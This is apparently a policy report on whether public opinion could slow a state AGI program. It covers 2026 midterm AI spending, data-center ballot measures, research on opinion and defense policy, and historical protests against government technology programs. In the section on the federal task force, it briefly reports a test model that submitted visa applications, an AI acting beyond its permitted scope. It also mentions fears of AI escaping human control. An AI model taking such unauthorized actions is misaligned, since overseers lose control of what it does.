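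Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates (59 percent) won, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Leading the Future, which wanted less regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85 percent) won, with two of its races still undecided at the time. Its higher win rate seems to conflict with Chow's claim in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

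The win rates are a poor guide to what voters thought of AI. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI. The Intercept analyzed federal filings and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Birnbaum and Allison reported that the networks' advertisements outside New York mostly avoided AI and dealt with more popular subjects. Many voters would therefore not have known that AI policy was the reason for the spending.

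Some winners also disagreed with the donors who helped them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race. He then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI.

The network's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in June. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him, and Public First about $15 million to support him. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Micah Lasher led Bores by 39.1 to 35 percent. Lasher had the governor's endorsement and $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the result did not show that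 voters rejected AI safety. The campaign was also not mainly about the danger of advanced AI. Another group that backed Bores ran advertisements blaming AI for noise, the loss of millions of jobs and data centers that drained the water supply.

Two other candidates who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won in November with Public First's help. Rutinel is the more useful example because he made his record on AI central to his campaign (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). His victory shows that a candidate can campaign on AI regulation and win, but the issue may not be why he won, since Democrats also won that night in places much less favorable to them.

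### Data centers on the ballot

The local ballot measures are the clearest evidence of how people vote on data centers alone, because voters don't have to weigh the issue against gas prices and everything else, as they do when choosing a senator. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 contests, according to a Ballotpedia count that Mills cited.

Some of the measures were outright bans or temporary moratoriums, while others only required local approval or changed zoning rules. One in Kansas prohibited a type of battery storage. The places that voted also do not represent the country. The Cato Institute pointed out that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and local opponents had the most reason to force a vote where they expected to win.

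People gave many reasons for their opposition, and few had to do with how fast AI was improving. In a survey reported in The Conversation, people explained their views in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28 percent of answers, quality of life in 15 percent, distrust of AI and its industry in 13 percent, and utility costs in 10 percent. When Navigator offered a list of concerns instead, energy use and higher bills came first at 44 percent, followed by water at 38 percent.

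These answers may understate how much people's feelings about AI affect their view of data centers. CBS found that people who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed data centers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stood for both rising energy prices and the fear of being replaced by AI. Data centers are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see and vote on, so some voters may oppose them as a way of objecting to AI as a whole.

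Local bans may still do little to slow AI, because companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute noted that Google had announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A national government running its own AGI program could seek out towns that want the work or build on its own land. Statewide limits would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governor's race, has promised a moratorium in a state central to the industry's plans.

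### Was it a mandate to slow AI?

Advocates of regulation said the results showed that voters wanted politicians to confront the AI industry. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Representative Greg Casar, whose plan with Bernie Sanders would pause advanced AI, described them as an "early tremor" of a larger upheaval.

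Carson pointed to the defeat of Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, as a sign that supporting data centers couldn't help a candidate. A super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to save her seat, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her loss shows that the industry's money could not overcome her party's unpopularity. But Democrats also gained Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and Iowa, and her opponent's technology platform emphasized protecting children online and removing phones from schools rather than slowing AI research.

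The Cato Institute concluded that AI was on many voters' minds but was "not a defining issue" for many of them. Cato favors light regulation, so it has as much interest in this conclusion as Carson has in his. The polls that asked for a single most important issue support Cato's view. But Cato accepted that AI may have influenced many voters in certain races, and that concern about AI was strong across the electorate. It disagrees with Public First about how many votes that concern changed.

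Even if AI had moved many votes, those voters may not have wanted slower development. Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. People who want a crackdown on drug companies do not usually want slower drug research. About two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, but they could have been thinking of jobs, fake videos or their electricity bills.

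Some voters objected to the speed of change. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said people were not angry about any one thing AI had done, but "felt like the world was spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. This is one adviser's impression, but it is consistent with the 64 percent who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Slowing AI research would address only part of what he described.

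The election also gave little support to the idea that campaigning on a race with China wins votes. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller and colleagues that the message "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it to. It might have worked better if the president had been popular and gas had been cheaper. But a leader who wanted to justify a fast government AGI program could not cite the 2026 election as proof that voters reward the argument.

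Politicians' beliefs about why people voted as they did may affect their decisions more than the actual reasons. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who works at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, predicted that members of Congress would now fear voters on AI more than the industry's money.

As opposition to data centers grew before the election, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", announced that it would stop issuing new permits for them. The state kept issuing some anyway, and shut down its automatic permit system only after the advocacy group Public Citizen found the new permits. Hinojosa attacked the pause as one "in name only" and defeated Abbott. A leader in charge of an unpopular AGI program could take this as a warning to slow down earlier and more convincingly, or as a sign that slowing down wins few votes.

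## Do democratic leaders follow public opinion on national security?

Democratic leaders often follow public opinion on national security when the issue is prominent and voters can see what the government has decided, as with the size of the defense budget. They follow it less on unfamiliar programs, where many citizens take their opinions from the leaders themselves. A state AGI program would probably be unfamiliar at first. Following public opinion would not always slow the program down. In one well-documented American case, Congress increased military spending because voters wanted it to.

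### When opinion changes, does policy follow?

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, looked at survey questions that pollsters had repeated between 1935 and 1979, noted where Americans' answers had shifted, and checked whether government policy had moved the same way. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, illustrated the method by asking whether spending on space exploration falls when public support for that spending falls over some years.

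Page and Shapiro found that when public opinion and policy both changed, they moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half the time expected by chance. The match was closest for large, lasting changes of opinion on salient issues. They believed that opinion was often a direct cause of policy, but warned against concluding that American government was responsive in general.

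Responsive politicians can also speed a program up. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, studied President Reagan's military buildup. He compared House members' 1981 votes on the defense budget with what people in their districts had said about defense spending during the 1980 campaign. He estimated that public demand for more defense spending had added almost $17 billion, or about 10 percent, to the Pentagon's appropriation for fiscal 1982. If voters came to see a state AGI program as a defense against China, they might push Congress to spend more on it.

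This pattern extends beyond the United States. *Representing Defense*, a study of the United States and four Western European democracies, found that public support had a more consistent influence on defense budgets than any other factor the researchers tested. But the link between opinion and policy may have weakened. The political scientist Alan Monroe found that American policy agreed with majority opinion 63 percent of the time from 1960 to 1979 and 55 percent from 1980 to 1991.

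### The public as a thermostat

People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast are comparing its current pace with the pace they would prefer. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, built a simple model of opinions like this:

R = P* − P

The public's relative preference, R, is the level of a policy it prefers, P*, minus the actual level, P. A thermostat turns the heat on when a room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. Similarly, in this model, people who want more defense spending stop asking for more once spending reaches the level they prefer.

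Wlezien tested the model on American defense spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured R as net support, the percentage of people who said the country spent too little on defense minus the percentage who said it spent too much. Nobody can observe P* directly, so he used dislike of the Soviet Union as a proxy for how much defense people thought they needed.

Suppose 40 percent of people say the government spends too little on defense and 20 percent say it spends too much, so net support for more spending is 20 points. By Wlezien's estimates, net support would rise by 11.5 points in a year if spending and feelings about the Soviet Union stayed the same, because people's preferred level of spending tended to grow. But each 1 percent increase in defense appropriations, after inflation, lowered net support by 2.7 points. A 10 percent increase would therefore lower it by 27 points, more than offsetting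 the 11.5-point rise, and net support would end the year at 4.5 points. An increase of about 4.3 percent would keep it at 20.

People want more defense spending when the threat is greater. If the share of people who disliked the Soviet Union minus the share who liked it grew by 10 points, net support for defense spending would rise by 6.6 points that year and another 6 the next. Fear of China could similarly make people want an AGI program to move faster.

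These estimates come from only 15 years of data, and they describe how the public reacts to policy, not how politicians react to the public. Wlezien argued that politicians have little incentive to represent people who don't notice what the government does. People at all levels of education did notice defense spending. They generally did not respond to appropriations for particular social programs, and they responded far less to social spending as a whole than to defense spending, at 0.18 points for each 1 percent. Wlezien thought this was because less information about social budgets reached the public.

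If the model applied to a state AGI program, slowing the program would reduce the demand to slow it further. That demand could disappear while the program was still dangerous, because the model depends on what people want, not on how safe the technology is. For the model to apply, the public would also have to know roughly how fast the program was going.

So far, rapid AI progress has not made Americans much more likely to want it slowed. Their opinions on AI have changed little since 2023, so either they now accept a faster pace than they did then or they don't follow the pace closely enough to react to it.

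### An experiment on Israeli legislators

Politicians may have helped create the opinions they later seem to follow. Holmberg pointed out in *Dynamic Opinion Representation* (1997) that Page and Shapiro did not examine how much political elites had shaped public opinion before it affected policy. The same doubt applies to most comparisons of past polls with policy decisions.

In an experiment reported in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) asked current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to imagine that terrorists had come through a tunnel from Lebanon and that the government was considering an attack on their bases. Some members, chosen at random, read that more than 75 percent of voters favored the attack, and the rest read that more than 75 percent opposed it. Members who read that the public favored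 the attack were more willing to use force. Members also expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political harm.

The researchers contacted 288 current and former members of parliament, and 87 answered, according to their *Supplementary Information For "Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies"*. With 87 people split into two groups, the study could detect a large effect but not measure its size precisely. About three-quarters of those who answered had left office and had no seat to lose. They may have been less sensitive to polls than sitting members, or more willing to admit that polls had influenced them.

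The scenario also made public opinion unusually hard to ignore. The press had covered the crisis extensively, citizens were demonstrating, and the security establishment was divided over a single yes-or-no decision. A president deciding whether to test an AGI system for three more months might face none of these pressures. The experiment is good evidence that opinion can influence security decisions, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

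Voters can also affect policy by choosing leaders who already agree with them. Tomz and colleagues asked citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between imaginary parties or candidates whose policies and personal traits varied at random. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. But voters in a real election have to look up the candidates' positions instead of seeing them side by side in a table, so AGI could have very little effect on their votes even if it had a large effect in an experiment like this one.

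### Whose opinion leaders follow

Other researchers have found that the public has little influence once they account for what powerful groups want. Jacobs and Page, in *Who Influences US Foreign Policy?* (2005), used decades of surveys in which the public, business leaders, labor leaders, experts and government officials answered similar foreign policy questions. Officials' views most consistently followed those of internationally oriented business leaders, then those of experts. The public had much less influence, except under particular conditions.

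Gilens and Page (2014) reached a similar conclusion about policy in general. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a proposed policy change, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then compared the influence of middle-income people, high-income people, and organized interest groups. High-income people and business groups had substantial influence, but middle-income people had almost none once the analysis accounted for those groups.

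Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same things. Peter Enns argued that middle-income and affluent people's support for policies rises and falls together, so a government that followed only the affluent would still give the middle much of what it wanted. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185. On those, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent.

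The critics have a good case that ordinary Americans often get the policies they favor, but have not shown that ordinary Americans cause those policies. The studies disagree about how much the opinions of middle-income Americans would count if affluent Americans changed their minds about an AGI program and those in the middle did not.

The findings about business may matter more for AGI than those about income, because a state program would depend on a few companies for chips, computing power and researchers. Those companies would have more direct access to the president than any group of voters. They might use it to ask for a faster program, but businesses disagree about AI, and the industry backed rival super PACs in the midterms.

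### How leaders shape opinion

Most people don't have time to study security policy, so they take cues from political elites. Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is the best-known account of how this works. In his theory, people pick up arguments from political debate, reject those they recognize as coming from the other side, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. When leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to share their view, but when the parties disagree, those people split along party lines.

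Berinsky applied this idea to war in *In Time of War* (2009). In one experiment, telling some Americans the true number of US deaths in Iraq, which many had guessed wrongly, made little difference to their support for the war. Their party loyalties mattered far more. Other researchers disagree about how far this goes. Christopher Gelpi, for example, argues that people also respond to events themselves, such as battlefield progress or failure.

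Presidents don't always succeed in moving opinion. *What Moves Public Opinion?* (Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, 1987) compared changes in Americans' policy preferences with what television news had reported between surveys. News commentators, experts and popular presidents tended to move the public toward their positions. Unpopular presidents did not, and interest groups tended to move the public away from their positions.

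Leaders would have unusual influence over public opinion about a new AGI program. Most voters would have no way to judge whether a system needed another six months of tests, or whether China was a year behind. If the president and the main opposition leaders agreed that the country had to move quickly, many voters would probably accept it. A later poll could show majority support for a fast program, and the government would appear to be following public opinion that it had created.

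Opinion about AI in general is harder to change, because most Americans formed a view of it before any government program existed. A president as unpopular on AI as Trump was in September would have trouble persuading the country as a whole, but might still persuade loyal supporters.

### When opinion binds a leader

These studies suggest that four conditions make it risky for a leader to ignore the public: voters care about the issue, they can identify the decision, elites openly disagree about it, and a credible opponent offers an alternative. The United States met only some of these conditions in autumn 2026.

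AI was becoming more important to voters, but for most it was still a secondary issue. Page and Shapiro found a close match between opinion and policy, but on issues that mattered more to people than AI did.

Voters also had no single decision to judge. The defense budget has a published total, whereas federal policy on the pace of AI consisted mostly of declining to restrict it. A public AGI program would give voters specific decisions to judge, because Congress would have to fund it and an official would have to approve each major step, so voters could blame a particular person for going ahead.

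Elites disagreed about the pace of AI development. The heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Lawmakers from both parties called for more action after some researchers warned that AI could kill humans within a decade, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Voters who wanted slower AI could therefore point to experts who agreed with them. Disagreement among elites might fade under a state program, because companies that depended on government contracts and scientists who needed a security clearance to keep their jobs would have less reason to criticize the pace.

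People who voted against Trump's party in November could not be sure that Democrats would slow AI down. Bernie Sanders wanted a pause, but Democrats had no common position on one. An opposition party might be even more reluctant to promise a slower AGI program if the president could then accuse it of letting China win.

### Trump's response in autumn 2026

Trump rejected a slowdown five weeks before the midterms but also took steps he could present as protecting the public. In late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported, and he later vowed never to "stifle" AI. On September 29 he said he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI, according to Cybernews.

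That same day Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and the Associated Press (2026) described it as a voluntary agreement under which the industry would in effect police itself.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* noted that the task force is not a regulator.

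Clayton defended speed as a way to reduce danger. "The risk of not being first is high," he said (quoted in Townhall, 2026), arguing that being first would make it easier to deal with the risks from adversaries. A voter who accepts this argument can worry about AI and still want the government to hurry. The argument depends on the assumption that the main danger comes from other countries, and it does little to address the fear that American systems could escape American control.

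Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter giving it 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

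Its most concrete project is a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other failures. Its leaders told companies they would not tolerate late reports, and their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to Hindustan Times, the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report such incidents.

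The Justice Department followed with its own Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on November 5, two days after the election. It will coordinate cases against criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI, and advise on rules that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that one of the task force's leaders wants to press companies to maintain internal safeguards. Later that month, Clayton also became temporary head of the White House cybersecurity office, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported, citing Axios. None of these steps restricts how quickly a company can develop AI.

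### Responsiveness, reassurance or neither?

Incident reporting is the main evidence that policy followed public opinion. Large majorities wanted AI kept under human control, and a government that hears quickly about an escaped system has a better chance of containing it. But most people also told pollsters they wanted AI to slow down, and Trump did the opposite. According to the Greek news site To Thema Online, officials told The Wall Street Journal that the task force would leave most risk management to the industry. Its charter also includes considering the possible harm from excessive regulation.

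Reassurance would mean trying to make people less worried without changing the policy that worried them. In Wlezien's terms, a leader who doesn't want to change policy (P) can try to change what people believe it is. Trump's new name for AI fits. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that he was still promoting the name in late November, when he said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make it mandatory. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, questioned whether the task force would produce real protections or was a public relations exercise.

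Trump may also have been responding to someone other than voters. The AI companies' leaders had asked for action, and a voluntary accord gave them a say in what that action would be, as one would expect from Jacobs and Page. The summer's hacking incidents would have required some government response even without an election.

The evidence so far fits reassurance best, with some responsiveness on incident reporting. Trump announced the task force 30 days before the election, but its 120-day deadline falls in mid-February 2027, so voters could know that it existed but not what it would recommend. The timing could be a coincidence, because four months is reasonable for a report on such a large subject. Representative Lori Trahan, another Democrat, objected that the effort lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Her party will control both chambers by the time the report is due. If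 the task force recommends a legal duty to report incidents and Trump supports it, the case for responsiveness will be stronger.

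## When has public pressure slowed a government technology program?

Public pressure has changed several American technology programs but has seldom stopped one. Of four programs that met strong opposition between the 1950s and the 1980s, only the supersonic airliner ended. Nuclear testing continued underground. Missile defense sites were moved away from cities, and the program later shrank. Most Americans wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. The freeze never happened, though the campaign for it may have brought President Reagan to arms talks sooner.

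### Nuclear tests, 1954–1963

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive fallout reached 236 people on nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and the news made fallout a worldwide concern. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), which compared more than 500 surveys with government decisions on arms control, found that almost all Americans were aware of nuclear issues but very few knew the details.

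They knew enough to dislike the tests. In 1957 and 1958, 63 percent of Americans favored a ban, according to PeaceVoice.

H-bomb testing had already been an issue in the 1956 presidential election. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, called for an end to the tests, and scientists took sides in public. Time's *The Campaign* reported that ten scientists at the California Institute of Technology backed Stevenson, and that the institute's president, Lee DuBridge, rebuked them for their "partisan stand". President Eisenhower attacked the proposal and won easily.

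The campaign may even have delayed a halt to testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*, Eisenhower's closest advisers gave him a proposal for a moratorium during the campaign, but he rejected it because he was unwilling to champion something Stevenson had proposed first. A president may find a restraint harder to accept once an opponent is campaigning on it.

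Pressure grew after the election. In 1957 Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, organized the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy. The next year, with protests growing at home and abroad, Eisenhower opened talks on a test ban and accepted a moratorium that the Soviet Union had started, according to History News Network. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The moratorium began four and a half years after Castle Bravo, and the treaty was signed more than nine years after it.

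Protest is probably why the talks were about testing at all. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) drew on his earlier research into antinuclear movements and found that Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, and that American and foreign protest convinced the administration that a test ban had to come first. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the details.

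Diplomacy shaped the final terms of the test ban treaty more than public pressure did. The National Security Archive lists world opinion and pressure from allies among the concerns behind the American position. Many Americans were not following the issue closely. Terchek (1970), in *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty*, cited a survey in which 22 percent of men and 47 percent of women had no opinion on the treaty or had not heard of it, while about 13 percent of each group opposed it.

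The treaty did little to slow weapons development, the closest parallel here to the pace of an AGI program. According to the National Security Archive, it helped development by making underground tests routine. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, had also sped them up as the administration moved toward talks. It carried out 24 explosions in Nevada in 1957, including one that showed underground testing was possible.

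The public lost much of its interest once the fallout was gone, a change the historian Paul Boyer described in *From Activism to Apathy*. Wlezien's thermostat model would predict this if people had mainly wanted less fallout rather than fewer weapons.

### Missile defense, 1967–1972

In September 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed missiles that would destroy incoming ones. Its main official purpose was to protect the United States from China, which had no missile that could reach it. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter from a 1970s book about scientists in politics, instead attributes the decision to the Johnson administration's desire to keep Republicans from accusing it of weakness in the 1968 campaign. Congressional hawks and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also pressed for the system, according to the National Security Archive.

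Few politicians objected at first. In June 1968 the Senate voted 72 to 12 against cutting $227.3 million from Sentinel, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

The Army had named ten areas it would survey for bases, eight of them near large cities, but many residents did not learn how close the bases might be until late 1968. That October John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory outside Chicago, read in his local paper that the Army was considering nearby sites. He and his colleagues studied the system for two weeks and then went to the press. On the morning of November 15, Chicagoans saw two-inch headlines about missile sites in the western suburbs.

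At one briefing, someone asked an Army colonel how far from Chicago the base could be and still work. He refused to answer "for security reasons". The Argonne scientists pointed out to reporters that anyone could work out the answer from the missile's published range of about 400 miles.

Most of the evidence of public opinion is local. In Westchester, Illinois, where the Army was considering the town dump as a site for a base, nearly 400 people came to a meeting and all but about 25 raised their hands against it. "We'd rather have the dump," said a woman who was circulating a petition. More than 2,000 people attended a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was getting 750 to 1,000 letters a week, almost all in opposition.

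Even politicians who favored missile defense took these complaints to Washington, because the bases would be in their own districts. Senator Henry Jackson, one of the staunchest supporters of missile defense, helped persuade the Army to move its Seattle site to a nearby island, where the residents objected too. Representative Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and lived half a mile from one of the proposed sites, began to express doubts. Melvin Laird, the new defense secretary, halted all work on Sentinel at the end of February 1969, 15 weeks after the Chicago headlines.

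Two weeks later President Nixon moved the bases away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard and changed its main purpose to protecting America's nuclear missiles. Many scientists who opposed missile defense anywhere saw little victory in this, because they feared the system would be easier to build once suburban residents were satisfied.

The protests had made missile defense a national issue. Voteview shows that an amendment to bar deployment failed 49 to 51 on August 6, 1969, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a tie on a related one. In 1970 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved two more bases to protect missiles but refused four meant to defend against China. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each country to two sites. Nixon had wanted 12. The administration then gave up even the site the treaty allowed near Washington, in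 the face of what the U.S. Army's *SMDC History* calls "congressional and popular opposition". The treaty came less than five years after McNamara's announcement.

Technical doubts helped turn the Senate. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin had argued in *Scientific American* in March 1968 that an attacker could get past such a system cheaply. In the 1969 debate, one senator cited "an impressive array of scientific skepticism" as his reason for opposing deployment, according to the Congressional Record. But the article came out three months before the 72-to-12 vote, so good technical arguments were not enough while voters paid no attention.

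The arms control talks helped keep Safeguard alive before the treaty limited it. In 1970 a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram in which the chief American negotiator called expansion essential to the talks' success. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty served several of Nixon's aims, so he might have wanted one even without the protests. But Laird later told Congress that he had accepted the treaty because he had concluded that the administration would never get the full system funded. Protest explains the 1969 halt well and probably also made the treaty more attractive to an administration that was losing in Congress.

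### The supersonic airliner, 1963–1971

In 1963, President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic transport, an airliner that flies faster than sound. Britain and France were already building the Concorde, and he wanted to keep America's lead in aviation. A supersonic plane makes a shock wave that people on the ground all along its route hear as a loud bang, called a sonic boom.

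In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration flew supersonic planes over Oklahoma City, causing eight sonic booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people filed complaints, and almost 5,000 claimed damages for broken glass and plaster. People elsewhere had to rely on what the government chose to tell them. Nixon commissioned two reviews of the supersonic transport program in 1969, and both were unfavorable. A congressman got the documents from one released, but the other, which recommended ending government support, stayed secret until long after the debate.

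A majority may never have wanted the program canceled. At the end of the Oklahoma City test, 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the sonic booms. *The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter of the book that describes the Sentinel protests, treats this as a poor result, because more than a quarter of the population would not have accepted them. The opponents seem to have made up for their smaller numbers with persistence.

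The most persistent opponent was William Shurcliff, who worked at a particle accelerator run by Harvard and MIT. In March 1967 he and a Harvard biologist founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran in his spare time, sending newsletters to its 4,000 members. Senator William Proxmire led the opposition in Congress. Garwin, who had led the secret review, testified that one supersonic transport would make as much noise on takeoff as 50 jumbo jets.

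The government's own experts were less free to speak. DuBridge, the Caltech president who had scolded Stevenson's supporters in 1956, was now Nixon's science adviser. He advised against the plane in March 1969 but supported it after Nixon decided to go ahead, telling one critic, "Congressman, I am a soldier."

Congress funded the plane by large majorities in 1969. In May 1970 the House approved more money by only 176 to 172, and in December the Senate voted against it, 52 to 41. The program ended in March 1971, when the House voted 215 to 204 and the Senate 51 to 46 to stop the funding, despite pressure from the administration, labor and industry, as The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported. An attempt to revive it later that year failed. By then, four years after Shurcliff founded his league, the government had spent nearly a billion dollars without flying a plane.

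The main rival explanation is cost. The plane's design had grown to more than twice the weight Kennedy proposed, and a study for the government had found "no economic justification" for the plane as early as 1963. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had more urgent uses for the money. But the unfavorable review was already public when Congress voted for the plane in 1969, and it barely affected the result. The plane's economics became a reason to vote against it only after environmental groups had made it an issue in the 1970 elections. An aide to Senator Warren Magnuson, whose state was home to Boeing, the plane's builder, later explained that trading votes and pressuring colleagues stop working when the whole country is watching.

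The program's opponents also had lucky timing. The race with Europe had begun to look less urgent, because one of Nixon's review panels thought the Concorde's prospects were "very much in doubt". American Heritage suggests the arguments for the plane might have prevailed if the project had been further along, with more money already spent and more jobs at stake.

### The nuclear freeze, 1980–1984

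In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. President Reagan took office the next year and began a large nuclear buildup. Members of his administration also spoke openly of fighting a nuclear war, which frightened many people into supporting Forsberg's proposed freeze.

The idea of a nuclear freeze was easy to understand, but many people had not heard of the movement. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites a March 1982 Newsweek poll in which 60 percent favored a freeze and 43 percent were unaware of the campaign for one. Those figures add up to more than 100, so at least some supporters had not heard of the campaign.

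Support for a nuclear freeze nonetheless remained high. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favor and 20 percent opposed, almost the same as the year before.

Activists took the nuclear freeze directly to voters. In the fall of 1982 it was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, and it lost only in Arizona and three of the localities. According to the campaign group Nukewatch, about 18 million people voted on it, and 60 percent of them were in favor. Ranney (1983) noted, however, that voters did not show unusually high interest in the measures.

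Congress was more cautious. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a milder one that Reagan supported. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November* reported that the White House had called or written to nearly every wavering member. In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 to 149. An amendment provided that any freeze would end unless arms reductions followed within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar resolution.

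The White House tried to weaken the nuclear freeze movement as well as outvote it. Maar found a memo in which one official argued that the administration would have to adopt the "freeze language" to win over the movement's supporters. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which Maar thinks slowed the campaign. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election and never negotiated a freeze.

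Historians disagree about whether the movement still changed Reagan's policy. Wittner believes it did. Soon after senators introduced a freeze resolution in 1982, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the fall of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

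Knopf argues more narrowly that Reagan had planned to put off arms talks until his buildup was complete, and that pressure from the antinuclear movement got him to start them earlier. Knopf's earlier statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), found that antinuclear protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control during the Cold War.

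Other historians, whom Maar criticizes, credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. The major agreements also came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union in 1985, when the American movement was already weakening. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had absorbed the ideas of Western peace activists, which may be true but is hard to measure. Knopf's claim depends least on guesses about what either leader privately believed. On that view, the movement took about two years to bring forward the start of strategic talks, which opened in 1982, but it did not get the halt in the arms race it had asked for.

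### What made pressure effective

| Program | What people feared | What politicians had to decide | What ended | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Fallout | Whether to stop testing, then whether to ratify a treaty | Tests in the atmosphere | Underground tests |
| Missile defense | Nuclear weapons near their homes | Yearly funding for named bases | City bases and most planned sites | A small system to protect missiles |
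| Supersonic airliner | Sonic booms, airport noise and wasted money | Yearly funding for one aircraft | The program | Nothing |
| Nuclear buildup | Nuclear war | Mostly nonbinding resolutions | Nothing, though Congress delayed one missile | The buildup |

The opponents who got results could usually point to local harm. Most of the scientists who fought Sentinel considered the arms race a far greater danger than an accidental explosion in Chicago, but the possible explosion drew people to the meetings. An AGI program's data centers could provoke the same kind of protest, but the government could move them, as it moved the missile bases. The fear that a system might escape human control, like the fear of nuclear war, is not tied to a particular place.

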